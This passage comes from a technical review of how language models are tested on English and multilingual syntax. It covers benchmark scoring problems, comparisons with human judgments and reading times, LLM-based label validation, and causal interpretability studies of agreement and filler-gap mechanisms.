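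The seven tree models in the table rank in nearly the reverse order on BLiMP from their order on the SG suites. I would not make much of this, since their BLiMP scores all lie within 2.6 points of each other. The lowest score, for the model without opening brackets, is also provisional because Wang and colleagues had not yet checked whether they counted some candidate sequences twice.

The two benchmarks use different scoring rules and test partly different things. BLiMP has no garden-path sentences, because both versions of a garden-path sentence are grammatical.

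Some of the tree models' advantage on BLiMP might come from how the sentences were scored. Wang and colleagues took the candidate trees for BLiMP from a separate parser, but on the SG suites each model had to search for its own. If the parser handles ungrammatical sentences poorly, its candidate trees will miss more of those sentences' probability and lower their scores. A tree model could then get some pairs right because of the parser. Wang and colleagues could check this by scoring BLiMP with the search they used for the SG suites.

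Huang and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they removed some of the graph features from their model. Without the depth feature, its SG score fell from 79.7 to 73.8, but its score on a tenth of BLiMP rose from 75.7 to 76.4. Without the number of links, the SG score fell to 75.3 and the BLiMP score rose to 76.5. The BLiMP changes are small enough to be noise. Whether the two features seem useless or essential therefore depends on which of the two benchmarks a researcher uses.

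The evidence is strongest where the benchmarks give similar results, and at 100 million parameters they consistently show a benefit from correctly placed brackets. At 500 million, trees help a great deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

### Scores close to 100%

An average can also fail to distinguish models because some circuits have become too easy. Wang and colleagues' plain-text model with 1 billion parameters already scored above 93% on three circuits, which leaves a better model less than 7 points to gain on each.

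The plain-text model's SG score of 88.01 is 12 points below the maximum. Licensing accounts for 4.2 of those points, Long-Distance Dependencies for 3.6, Agreement for 2.0, and the other three circuits together for 2.2. So half of the SG score now comes from circuits that can barely affect a comparison between models of this size or larger.

A score of 100% on a small circuit also doesn't rule out errors on other sentences of the same kind. A model that fails on about 5% of center-embedding sentences would still pass all 56 items in that circuit about 6% of the time.

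English agreement shows the same problem in larger and newer models. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested 42 open-weight language models on subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. In English, the largest model from each family they compared scored between 96.0% and 99.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 99.4%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model's 99.0%, but across all the languages the larger model was ahead by 90.2% to 86.9%. The larger model was significantly better in 48 languages by McNemar's test, and the smaller one in none. OLMo 2, with 32 billion parameters, had the highest English score, 99.5%, but averaged only 82.7% across all the languages.

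These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have even less room to improve on simple English agreement. The suites in the SG score are harder because they have distractors and stricter criteria. But they are small, so a model that fails one such sentence in a hundred would fail about eight items in total.

### Constructions and languages outside the suites

A model can only lose points on constructions that the suites contain. The suites are all in English, and Hu and colleagues are generous in counting 16 of 47 textbook phenomena as covered. For example, they include "parts of speech" because a model needs to distinguish nouns from verbs to handle sentences like "What he did was eat a hot meal".

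Jumelet and colleagues' benchmark has the opposite limitation. It has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, but the only phenomenon it tests is agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, in number, person or gender. Writing such pairs by hand for a hundred languages would be impractical, so the researchers automated the work in four steps:

- They took sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have annotated the grammar of each sentence, and found the subjects and their verbs.
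- They checked whether each language really requires the agreement in question.
- They replaced the verb with another of its forms, such as the plural instead of the singular, using dictionaries of word forms.
- They kept at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement, choosing them so that easy and hard sentences were evenly represented.

The second step is necessary because a rule that is strict in English may be optional in other languages. In the annotated Turkish texts, 84% of plural subjects that came before their verb had a singular verb, compared with about 1% in Dutch. Marking the singular verb as wrong in a Turkish pair would penalise a model for correctly learning the language. Jumelet and colleagues therefore calculated how often the verb's form matched the subject's and dropped any type of agreement for which the rate was significantly below 90%.

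Averages over languages hide differences, as the SG score does. The largest Llama 3 model and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 tied at 90.2%, but Llama was ahead on the languages with the least text on the web (81.1% to 78.3%) and Gemma was ahead on the middle group (96.3% to 93.9%). Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a set of small models that each learned a single language from at most a gigabyte of text. In the 70 languages where they could compare the two, Goldfish was significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 and significantly worse in seven.

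Covering many languages doesn't make up for testing a narrow range of constructions. For example, the benchmark tests Georgian agreement but not case marking, the system by which nouns change their endings to mark subjects and objects. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) provides 370 tests of case marking. The subject of a Georgian sentence takes the nominative case in the present tense, the ergative in the past, and the dative in the perfective ("has built"). Each test offers all three forms of a noun, and a model passes if it gives the correct one the highest probability, so chance is 33%.

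A version of GPT-2 trained for Georgian averaged 52% over the seven tasks. It scored between 66% and 70% on the four tasks where the nominative was correct, 34% and 38% on the two that required the dative, and 16% on the one that required the ergative. These scores look more like a preference for the nominative, whatever the sentence requires, than the partial knowledge of the whole system that the average suggests. A model that mostly followed frequency would be expected to show this preference, since the nominative occurs 11,438 times and the ergative 475 times in the collection of Georgian texts that Gallagher and Heyer used.

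### What a comparison should report

Readers need to know which suites a score covers, whether an item counts as correct only if all its inequalities hold, and how the results were averaged. For a syntactic language model, they also need to know where its trees came from. Without this information, scores from different papers are not comparable, even if the papers used the same sentences.

Pass counts for each suite are more useful than percentages because readers can calculate any average they prefer and find mistakes more easily. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 94.74% on Center Embedding for their plain-text model with 1 billion parameters. That rate is impossible with 56 items, since 53 passes would be 94.64%. The difference hardly affects the SG score, but it suggests either an error or a different set of items, and readers could have told which from a published count.

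Publishing the result of every model on every item would be better still. The file would have only 842 rows, and anyone could use it to run McNemar's test on any two models or to check whether two models with the same score fail on the same sentences. Researchers could also leave out any items that turn out to have faulty labels and recalculate the scores without running the models again.

Papers should also report the average score and its spread over several training runs with different random starting points, at least for models small enough to retrain. When retraining is too expensive, as with models of a billion parameters, papers should state that a two-point gap between single runs is not evidence that one design is better.

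A higher average score is not enough to show that one model has learned more syntax than another. A paper that makes this claim should also report each circuit's score and chance level, and note any scores close to 100%. The claim is much better supported if the model scores higher on most circuits and on a second benchmark with different sentences and a different scoring rule.

Larger suites would also help. Suppose that two models disagree on 15% of items, as the two dependency models did, and that one is truly 2 points better than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, a researcher would need about:

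0.15 × (2.8 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,900 items

That is three and a half times as many as the present suites contain, and more would be needed if the new items shared verbs and sentence patterns. With the existing 841 items, the smallest gap a researcher could detect equally reliably is about 3.7 points.

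## How people perform on the same tests

A model that passes 80% of the items in a suite may be missing something that every speaker of English knows, or it may be doing about as well as an ordinary reader. To find out which, researchers have asked people to choose between the two sentences of a minimal pair and have timed people reading test sentences word by word. These experiments also found pairs in which native speakers prefer the sentence labelled unacceptable.

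### Choosing between two sentences

Marvin and Linzen gave 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the same choice as their models. Each participant saw 76 pairs of sentences, with both sentences on the screen together, and picked the more acceptable one from each pair. Ten pairs tested only simple agreement, as in "The author laughs", and the researchers dropped the 16 people who got more than one of these wrong.

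| Construction | Example (tested word in bold) | People | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author **laughs** | 96% | 94% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 85% | 57% |
| Agreement across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 88% | 56% |
| Agreement across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 85% | 50% |
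| Agreement inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 78% | 84% |
| Reflexive, simple | The senators embarrassed **themselves** | 96% | 83% |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 87% | 55% |
| "Ever" across a relative clause | No authors that the security guards like have **ever** been famous | 81% | 41% |

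People's score on simple agreement partly reflects the filter, which kept only participants who got at least nine of the ten pairs right. On the harder constructions, distractors lowered people's scores by about ten points, while the LSTM's fell to around chance.

Inside an object relative clause, the order reversed. "Love" comes right after its subject, "the parents", so a model that matches each verb to the nearest noun gets it right. People did worse here than on any other construction in the experiment. Marvin and Linzen suggest that people confuse the sentence's two subjects, and so are misled by "the farmer" even though it is further away. The LSTM's errors depended more on which noun was nearest. Similar accuracies can therefore come from different kinds of error. The three Agreement suites cannot detect the kind people make here, because the verb they test always belongs to the first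 noun phrase.

People would also score lower if, as in the test suites, they had to get both versions of an item right. With a singular subject and a plural distractor ("The author that the ministers like laughs"), people chose the right verb 90% of the time. With a plural subject and a singular distractor, they chose it 77% of the time. They would therefore get both right on between 67% and 77% of items, depending on how far their errors overlap. The LSTM's rates were 51% and 18%, so it would pass at most 18%. The published GPT-2 scored 63% on the corresponding suite, which has too few items to show clearly that it does worse than people. The human range is also rough, because each percentage is based on one answer from each of about 84 participants.

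Some of the human errors are hard to explain as distraction. When both nouns were plural, so that neither noun matched the wrong verb, people still chose wrongly in 20% of cases. Marvin and Linzen had not expected this and do not explain it.

Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored seven points below individual people on BLiMP overall, but above them on three of the twelve phenomena: reflexive pronouns (99.6% against 97.5%), agreement between words like "that" and their nouns (93.3% against 92.2%) and ellipsis (86.6% against 85.0%). It was furthest behind on quantifiers, as in "No boy knew fewer than six guys" (71.3% against 86.6%), and on islands (70.6% against 84.9%).

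Across the 67 sets of pairs, the neural models' accuracies correlated moderately with people's and more strongly with each other's, reaching 0.9 for the LSTM and Transformer-XL, which were both trained on Wikipedia. Warstadt and colleagues take this as a sign that neural networks share some biases that people don't have. Models have closed the overall gap to people on the easier phenomena since these 2019 results, but comparing error patterns is still more informative than comparing overall accuracy.

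### Reading one word at a time

Reading times match surprisal more closely than choices between two complete sentences do, because people making those choices can reread and compare the sentences, while a model reading from left to right cannot. In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) collected reading times for sixteen suites adapted from the 2020 set.

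Participants did a version of the Maze task, in which they build a sentence by choosing at each step between a word that continues it and one that doesn't. A wrong choice ends the trial. The time a person takes to choose the right word measures how hard that word is to fit into the sentence. In the Maze task, the delay from a difficult word falls on the word itself, whereas in ordinary self-paced reading, where people press a key to reveal each word, much of it shows up on the words that follow.

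In the usual Maze task, participants choose which of two words continues the sentence. This doesn't work for ungrammatical test sentences, because neither option continues the sentence at the critical word. In their Interpolated Maze, Wilcox and colleagues paired the critical word with an invented non-word and told participants to choose the real word. They also put non-words at about a quarter of the other positions so that participants couldn't use them to locate the violation.

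About 30 people read each item. Wilcox and colleagues averaged their reading times and applied the suites' criteria, with slower reading in place of higher surprisal. They called the share of comparisons that went in the predicted direction a consistency score. They scored each comparison separately, so chance is 50%.

People and models scored about equally. The paper reports that people were above chance on 13 of the 16 suites, but it names four exceptions: three of the four reflexive suites, and agreement across an object relative clause. Suites that were easier for people were generally easier for the models, with correlations from 0.45 for Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM to 0.71 for GPT-2.

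The size of the slowdown gave a different result. Wilcox and colleagues estimated how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reaction time, then multiplied that by the difference in surprisal between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the product would match the human slowdown.

| Model | Milliseconds per bit | Average gap between predicted and human slowdown | Suites (of 16) with the prediction outside the human 95% interval |
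|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.0 | 95 ms | 7 |
| RNNG | 19.0 | 107 ms | 8 |
| LSTM (Gulordava and colleagues) | 8.8 | 117 ms | 9 |
| JRNN | 0.5 | 126 ms | 12 |

The models systematically predicted too small a slowdown. In a second analysis, Wilcox and colleagues fitted the relation between surprisal and the time people took on the other parts of the sentences, then used it to predict times at the critical words. The average error was 163 ms in grammatical sentences and 244 ms in ungrammatical ones.

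The researchers conclude that the models are less sensitive to grammatical violations than people are. They calculate that GPT-2 would match people on 90% of the tests if each bit of surprisal had four times its estimated effect, and that the RNNG would do so at eleven times. However, part of the human delay may have nothing to do with prediction. At a violation, participants have to select a word that clearly doesn't fit, and they may hesitate before doing so. The researchers checked that switching to non-words did not slow people down in general, and every comparison was between two trials with non-words, but this does not rule out hesitation specifically over words that don't fit.

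### Garden-path sentences at a larger scale

Reading times vary so much that small studies can establish the direction of an effect but not its size. In 2023, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues reported self-paced reading times from 2,000 people in *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. The test sentences covered seven constructions, including three types of garden path. Every participant also read 40 ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to estimate the effect of one bit of surprisal on reading time.

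| Construction | Slowdown on the word after the critical one |
|---|---|
| "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers **conducted** the midnight raid" | 202 ms |
| "After the woman moved the mail **disappeared** mysteriously" | 150 ms |
| A noun that looks like a verb's object but begins a new clause | 64 ms |
| Agreement error: "When the magician moves, the cards **disappears** mysteriously" | 57 ms |

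For the first construction, an LSTM predicted a slowdown of 6.6 ms and GPT-2 predicted 7.1 ms. GPT-2's prediction was about 28 times too small. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses round numbers, 4 bits at 2 ms per bit, and estimates that the prediction is nearly 40 times too small.

No plausible difference in surprisal could explain this gap. In the ordinary sentences, each extra bit of GPT-2 surprisal on a word added about 1.6 ms to the reading time on the next word. At that rate, a 202 ms delay would require about 125 extra bits on "conducted", so the word would have to be 2¹²⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the clear one.

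The models predicted about the same difficulty for all three types of garden path sentence, although people found the first clearly harder than the second and the second harder than the third. Within each type, surprisal accounted for less than half of the explainable variation between sentences. For agreement errors, it accounted for very little of that variation.

Huang and colleagues tested only two models, the newer one from 2019. They doubt that better models would help, because other researchers have found that larger transformers predict text better than GPT-2 but fit human reading times worse. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) had already reported that surprisal about sentence structure predicts some difficulty, but less than people experience.

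One explanation is that readers who misread the structure of a sentence have to go back and work it out again, which takes time that next-word probability doesn't account for. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) proposes instead that the difficulty depends on how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about the structure, and tests this on the data from the 2,000 readers.

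These results are not evidence against a model's grasp of syntax. The garden-path sentence about the soldiers is grammatical, yet it slowed people more than three times as much as an agreement error. So reading time measures processing difficulty, whatever its cause. A model that predicted English text perfectly could assign "conducted" the right probability and still predict a delay of only a few milliseconds.

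A high score on the Garden-Path Effects circuit doesn't show that a model predicts the size of the human effect. The criteria only require surprisals to differ in the right direction, so a model can pass every item while predicting a thirtieth of the human effect.

### Which labels people accept

BLiMP's human judges agreed with its labels on 96.4% of pairs by majority vote and 88.6% of the time individually. Carelessness cannot account for both figures. If each of 20 judges had an independent 11.4% chance of making a mistake on every pair, half or more of them would make a mistake on the same pair about once in 40,000 pairs. The majority did not agree with the label on about 12 of 335 pairs. The disagreement is concentrated on particular pairs, where the label may not describe how these judges use English.

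In some of the disputed pairs, both sentences are bad. In one set, the intended answer is "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" rather than "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain", and individuals chose it only 61% of the time. Other disputes come from dialect. Warstadt and colleagues note that some speakers would accept "Suzy don't lie", which BLiMP marks as wrong, so a model that had learned such a dialect would lose points.

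The source of the labels also matters. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) took its Quebec French pairs from a language-advice website run by the provincial government, which recommends some usages and discourages others. Twelve native speakers judged every pair. On average, 96% of them agreed with the majority on the choice between the verb endings "-é" and "-er", but only 70% did on sentences that leave a preposition without its noun.

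People can agree with the labels much more often when the test sentences are written carefully. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) wrote about 500 Romanian sentence pairs by hand and showed each to at least 50 native speakers, who chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. The majority agreed with the label on 487 of the 488 pairs with a clear grammatical contrast. The participants were mostly students and the sentences were short, with a median of six words, so writing the pairs by hand may not fully explain the high agreement. Still, the result suggests that much of the human shortfall on BLiMP comes from its generated sentences or its paid online judges rather than from limits on what speakers know.

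### Language models as validators

Human judges are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders may want to have a language model check the labels instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on the 348 BLiMP pairs that people had judged and on 1,693 French pairs from QFrBLiMP. They counted a label as rejected if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Judges rejected 19 BLiMP labels and 112 QFrBLiMP labels.

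Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna as validators. Each model chose the better sentence of every pair, as the human judges had, and separately rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. Tang and Qu also formed panels of one, three and five human judges, and scored both the models and the panels against the judges who were not on the panels.

On BLiMP, the models that chose between sentences identified only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single human judge identified 47%. The models still agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Both results follow from how few labels people rejected. A validator that approved every label would be right on 329 of the 348 pairs (94.5%) but would identify none of the rejected labels.

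The rating method recovered more of the rejected pairs (38% to 52%), but it also flagged many good ones. A single judge isn't reliable either, since other people supported the label on about five of every six pairs that one judge flagged. The estimates are also imprecise because the English data contains only 19 rejected pairs.

Tang and Qu then asked which good pairs someone building a test suite would lose by deleting everything a validator flagged. They chose Gemini's ratings as their main filter before scoring any models. They then ran ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs whose label people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs the filter flagged than on those it accepted. This figure combines both datasets, and most of the flagged pairs were French. On BLiMP alone, the gap was 15.7 points (95% interval 2.7 to 28.9).

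Part of the gap exists because some pairs are hard for both people and models. Pairs that a single human judge flagged were harder for the models by 13.7 points. Pairs that a majority of three judges flagged were harder by 21.7 points, about the same as for the main filter. But the filter flagged 19% of the good pairs, while the three judges flagged only 6%, so deleting the pairs it flags removes far more valid, difficult ones.

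Deleting the flagged pairs raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random changed nothing. At most two of the 45 pairs of models changed order in the ranking, so the filter distorts comparisons between models and people much more than comparisons among models. A repeat of the experiment on Dutch, with every choice fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. Deleting the flagged pairs there raised scores by only 1.6 points more than random deletion did.

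Tang and Qu suspect that validators and tested models have learned the same preferences from similar text, although their data show only a correlation. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "copinages" to the English loanword "plugs", but eight of the ten models preferred "plugs", and six of the seven validators flagged the pair.

Something similar may happen when a model writes the pairs. Popa and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 generate 6,000 more Romanian pairs and kept the 5,942 that human annotators unanimously accepted. Four existing models scored 3 to 9 points higher on these than on the handwritten items, but the small models they trained from scratch did not consistently score higher. One possible explanation is that Claude tends to write sentences that other well-trained models also assign high probability to, though pairs that annotators accept unanimously may simply be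 easier.

### What "human-like" should mean

Human errors on these tests have at least two sources, which call for different standards for models. If a person knows the rule but slips, as most people occasionally do with a distractor, there is no reason for a model to copy the mistake. Marvin and Linzen do not treat human accuracy as an upper bound, and in their 2019 summary they describe matching people as a first step towards models that make no errors. But if native speakers disagree with the label, a model that scores higher than they do is only matching the labels chosen by the benchmark's writers. On BLiMP, the last three or four percentage points below 100% come from such disagreements.

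Researchers who use a model to explain human reading need a stricter standard. The model should make errors on the same sentences as people, and to the same degree. An agreement score of 100% would therefore count against a model, since readers are not that accurate.

For Agreement, the labels are mostly reliable and the human errors look like slips, so 100% is a reasonable target for a model's grammar. In one exception, half of the Quebec judges preferred "La majorité des amis de Pierre organise", with a singular verb, to the plural "organisent" that the benchmark labels correct. None of the seven validators flagged the pair.

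The Licensing category includes tests on which people did well and tests on which they did badly. In the suites with "any" and "ever", Wilcox and colleagues found that people did about as well on the comparison that tests scope as on the others, while the models did much worse on it. On reflexives, people did badly when the subject was singular, as in "The lawyer who the judges fear hurt herself". They read the plural "themselves" relatively quickly even there. Many speakers now use "they" for a single person, so "themselves" may seem less wrong to them than the suite assumes. The models' difficulty was specific to "herself". A model's Licensing average can therefore be close to the human one even when their results on the two kinds of suite differ, so researchers should compare the two kinds separately.

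The Garden-Path Effects tests use human difficulty as the standard. In the suite about "kicked" and "forgotten", people's average reading times and the surprisals of all four models met the criteria on most items.

In the Long-Distance Dependencies circuit, people and models differ on filled subject positions, where failing a test does not necessarily mean making a grammatical error. After "I know who", readers slow down at "my mother" because they expect a gap there. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that this expectation is weaker in the models.

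None of the sixteen suites come from Gross Syntactic Expectation or Center Embedding, so these reading data include no human score to compare with a model's for those two circuits.

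## Whether the six groups match mechanisms inside the network

Hu and colleagues grouped their suites by the kind of processing each construction seems to need. If the groups also describe how a model works, suites in the same group should depend largely on the same parts of the network, and suites in different groups on different parts. Pass rates can't show whether this is true, because a model could pass two suites using entirely separate parts. To find out, researchers have to measure and change what happens inside the model while it processes a sentence.

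### Four methods

A transformer processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a vector with one number per unit, called that unit's activation for the token. Later layers use these vectors and add to them, so any information about the subject that affects the model's prediction of the verb has to pass through these vectors.

Researchers locate units by running grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical partners through the model and picking the units whose activations differ most between the two. These units respond to the contrast, but the model may not need them.

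Ablation tests whether the model depends on a chosen set of units. The researcher sets those units to zero, or to an average value, and measures accuracy again. If accuracy falls much further than it does after removing the same number of random units, the model depended on the chosen ones.

A more precise method is to swap activations between paired sentences. The researcher runs the model on a source sentence, "The authors near the senators", and copies an activation from it into a run on the base sentence, "The author near the senators". If the model now makes "are" more probable than "is", the copied activation carried the number of the subject. Copying the whole output of a component is called activation patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only one aspect of the vector. It learns a direction a, of length 1, and changes the base vector b to match the source vector s along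 that direction alone:

b + (s·a − b·a) a

For example, if b is (1, 4), s is (3, 9) and a is (1, 0), the result is (3, 4). The first number now matches the source, and the second is unchanged.

The usual score for a swap adds two log-ratios, one from before the swap and one from after it:

ODDS = ln [P(is) / P(are)] before + ln [P(are) / P(is)] after

If "is" is 8 times as probable as "are" before the swap and "are" is 8 times as probable as "is" afterwards, the score is about 4.2. A swap with no effect scores 0.

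Finally, a researcher can train a probe to predict a property of a sentence from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

### *CausalGym* and learning in stages

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) turned the SyntaxGym suites into tests for these methods. They kept only grammatical openings, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", and mixed words from different items to generate hundreds of pairs. From the 33 suites they count in the original release, they dropped the two on center embedding, which did not yield pairs of grammatical sentences, merged the six on reflexives into three, and added a task on gender, for a total of 29 tasks. They tested nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order.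 These models are now old and small, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

DAS changed the models' predictions far more than any other method. However, it learns its direction by trying to change the output, so it might succeed even where the model has no relevant mechanism. To check, the researchers replaced the expected words with arbitrary ones, so that in the gender task, for instance, the model had to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". They then subtracted the effect on this control task. These are the averages for the 1-billion-parameter model:

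| Source of the direction | ODDS | ODDS after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two average activations | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After the subtraction, DAS was no better than a probe. It even found effects in an untrained network. A high DAS score on its own is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism.

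Arora and colleagues also followed two tasks through the training of the same model. One compared "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where "any" can come next, with the same sentence beginning with "The". After 1,000 training steps, swapping had an effect only at the word that differed and at the main verb. It also had an effect at "has" by step 2,000 and at "that" by step 3,000. In the finished model, information about "no" passed through "that" in the early layers and "has" in the middle layers before it reached the verb. The mechanism for the other task, filler-gap, took longer to develop, and the main verb became part of it only after step 10,000.

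They concluded that the model learned both mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. The snapshots show new positions becoming important, but are too far apart to rule out fast, continuous growth between them. Kumon and Yanaka, who tested the same model at several checkpoints, found that swapping effects for filler-gap dependencies rose steadily with training. The effect for embedded questions was close to its final level by step 4,000, while the effect for pseudo-clefts, which are about 15 times rarer in English text, was still below its final level at step 10,000.

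CausalGym groups its tasks under Hu and colleagues' headings, but the researchers learned a separate direction for each task and did not test it on the others. The experiment shows that each task has a mechanism that swapping activations can find, but not whether tasks under the same heading share one.

### Units for agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked directly for shared units in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they compared the size of every unit's activation at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the 1% of units with the clearest difference. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 1,600 units, so they kept 768 of its 76,800 units for each set.

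The researchers defined the overlap between two sets of pairs as the percentage of selected units that the two sets share. Two random selections would share about 1%. When the researchers split a single set in half and selected units from each half separately, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95%, so the selection is fairly stable.

Most sets shared few units, and no unit in any model was selected for all 67. Sets on agreement overlapped more. The average overlap within each category was 69% for agreement between nouns and words like "this", 40% for subject-verb agreement, and 23% for agreement between pronouns and their antecedents. Each of these categories also overlapped with the other two by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for sets unrelated to agreement.

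Some of this sharing may come from detecting an odd word rather than an agreement error. In a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with one of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. They take this as evidence that the agreement units mainly track syntax, because 13% is lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But it is only two percentage points below the lowest of those overlaps, and well above the overlap with other kinds of grammatical error.

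Ablating the selected units did hurt performance on held-out pairs from the same set:

| Units removed | Drop in accuracy, selected units | Drop in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1%, set to an average value | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

The difference from random units is clear in the first two rows and small in the others. Two models also account for most of the effect. Removing 1% of units caused a drop of 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but the drop averaged 3.9 points in the other five models and was 0.8 in DeepSeek.

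These ablations show that the units selected for a set matter for that set. Testing whether types of agreement share a mechanism would require removing the units selected for one type, such as subject-verb agreement, and measuring the effect on another, such as pronoun agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' evidence for sharing is correlational, and they say that the importance of the shared units still needs such causal tests.

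### Fillers, gaps and three attention heads

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia models, including questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). They learned a DAS direction from some constructions and used it to swap activations in another. If the swap made the model expect a gap there, the constructions shared a mechanism.

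The directions transferred well between constructions, and significantly better than to either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, and the other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, where the next token is also either "him" or a full stop. The second control rules out the possibility that the directions only make a full stop more probable.

Transfer was stronger when both fillers referred to people or both to things, a distinction that standard accounts of English filler-gap dependencies leave out. It tended to run from frequent constructions to rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees too few examples of a rare construction to develop a separate mechanism for it. They also tested directions learned from one-clause sentences on two-clause sentences. The effect fell at the first verb and recovered only near the second verb, where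 the gap could appear.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether a model trained on about as many words as a child hears by age 12 also uses a shared mechanism for different constructions. They compared questions with topicalization ("The book, the author read"), which hardly occurs in speech to children. After 100 million tokens, directions learned and tested on the same construction scored 10.6 for questions and 9.8 for topicalization. Directions learned on topicalization and tested on questions scored 7.8, and those learned on questions and tested on topicalization scored 6.2. So the two constructions shared much of the mechanism, but not all of it.

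Desai and Nair were surprised that transfer from questions was weaker. They had expected the frequent construction, questions, to help the rare one, topicalization, partly because they read the earlier study by Boguraev and colleagues as showing that topicalization mostly receives transfer. But that study reported that topicalization received surprisingly little, so the new result fits it. The difference between the two directions disappeared with further training.

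Desai and Nair conclude that models need far more input than children, because the effects were weak after 10 million tokens and children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at 18 months. The comparison is indirect, since a child's looking or listening behaviour and an ODDS score measure different things.

Kumon and Yanaka give a reason to be cautious about both studies, because in their tests DAS directions failed on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, while activation patching gave the same results as before. Their own evidence for shared mechanisms comes from patching, which involves no training. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, patching attention heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer and head number, both counted from zero) had a large effect on all seven constructions. These heads carry information about the filler to the verb, where the model predicts whether an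 object comes next. The same heads stood out in 20 sentences from real text, and larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also used a small shared set of heads.

By contrast, Kumon and Yanaka found no single shared mechanism for polarity items. They compared eight contexts that license "any" or "ever", including "no", "only", questions and "if", and the most important heads and layers varied between contexts. They suggest this is because licensing depends on meaning as well as structure, and the contexts differ in meaning.

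They then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and retested the model on BLiMP. Factors above 1 improved or maintained accuracy on all the filler-gap sets, including some with gaps in positions the patching experiment had not covered. Accuracy also rose noticeably in other categories, including islands, polarity items and quantifiers. Subject-verb agreement improved too, but only in the sets with a distractor between subject and verb. The trends on SyntaxGym were similar, with exceptions such as the subject-gap suite discussed earlier. Amplifying three unrelated heads by the same factors would be a useful control.

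The gain on agreement seems to conflict with Boguraev and colleagues' finding that filler-gap directions had little effect on agreement. Both results could be true if the heads move several kinds of information from an earlier word to the verb, with the subject's number and the presence of a filler stored along different directions. Kumon and Yanaka similarly suspect that the heads track hierarchical structure in general.

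### A signal for ungrammatical sentences

Roni Katzir objected to reading grammar from probability because a model may be unable to tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested this with a probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained the probe, a linear classifier, to separate the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token. The training data included no benchmark sentences.

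They compared the probe with the average log-probability per token in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all six models and include the 95% confidence intervals:

| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, sentences unpaired (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, a set of 10,657 single sentences (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
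| SyntaxGym, sentences unpaired (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

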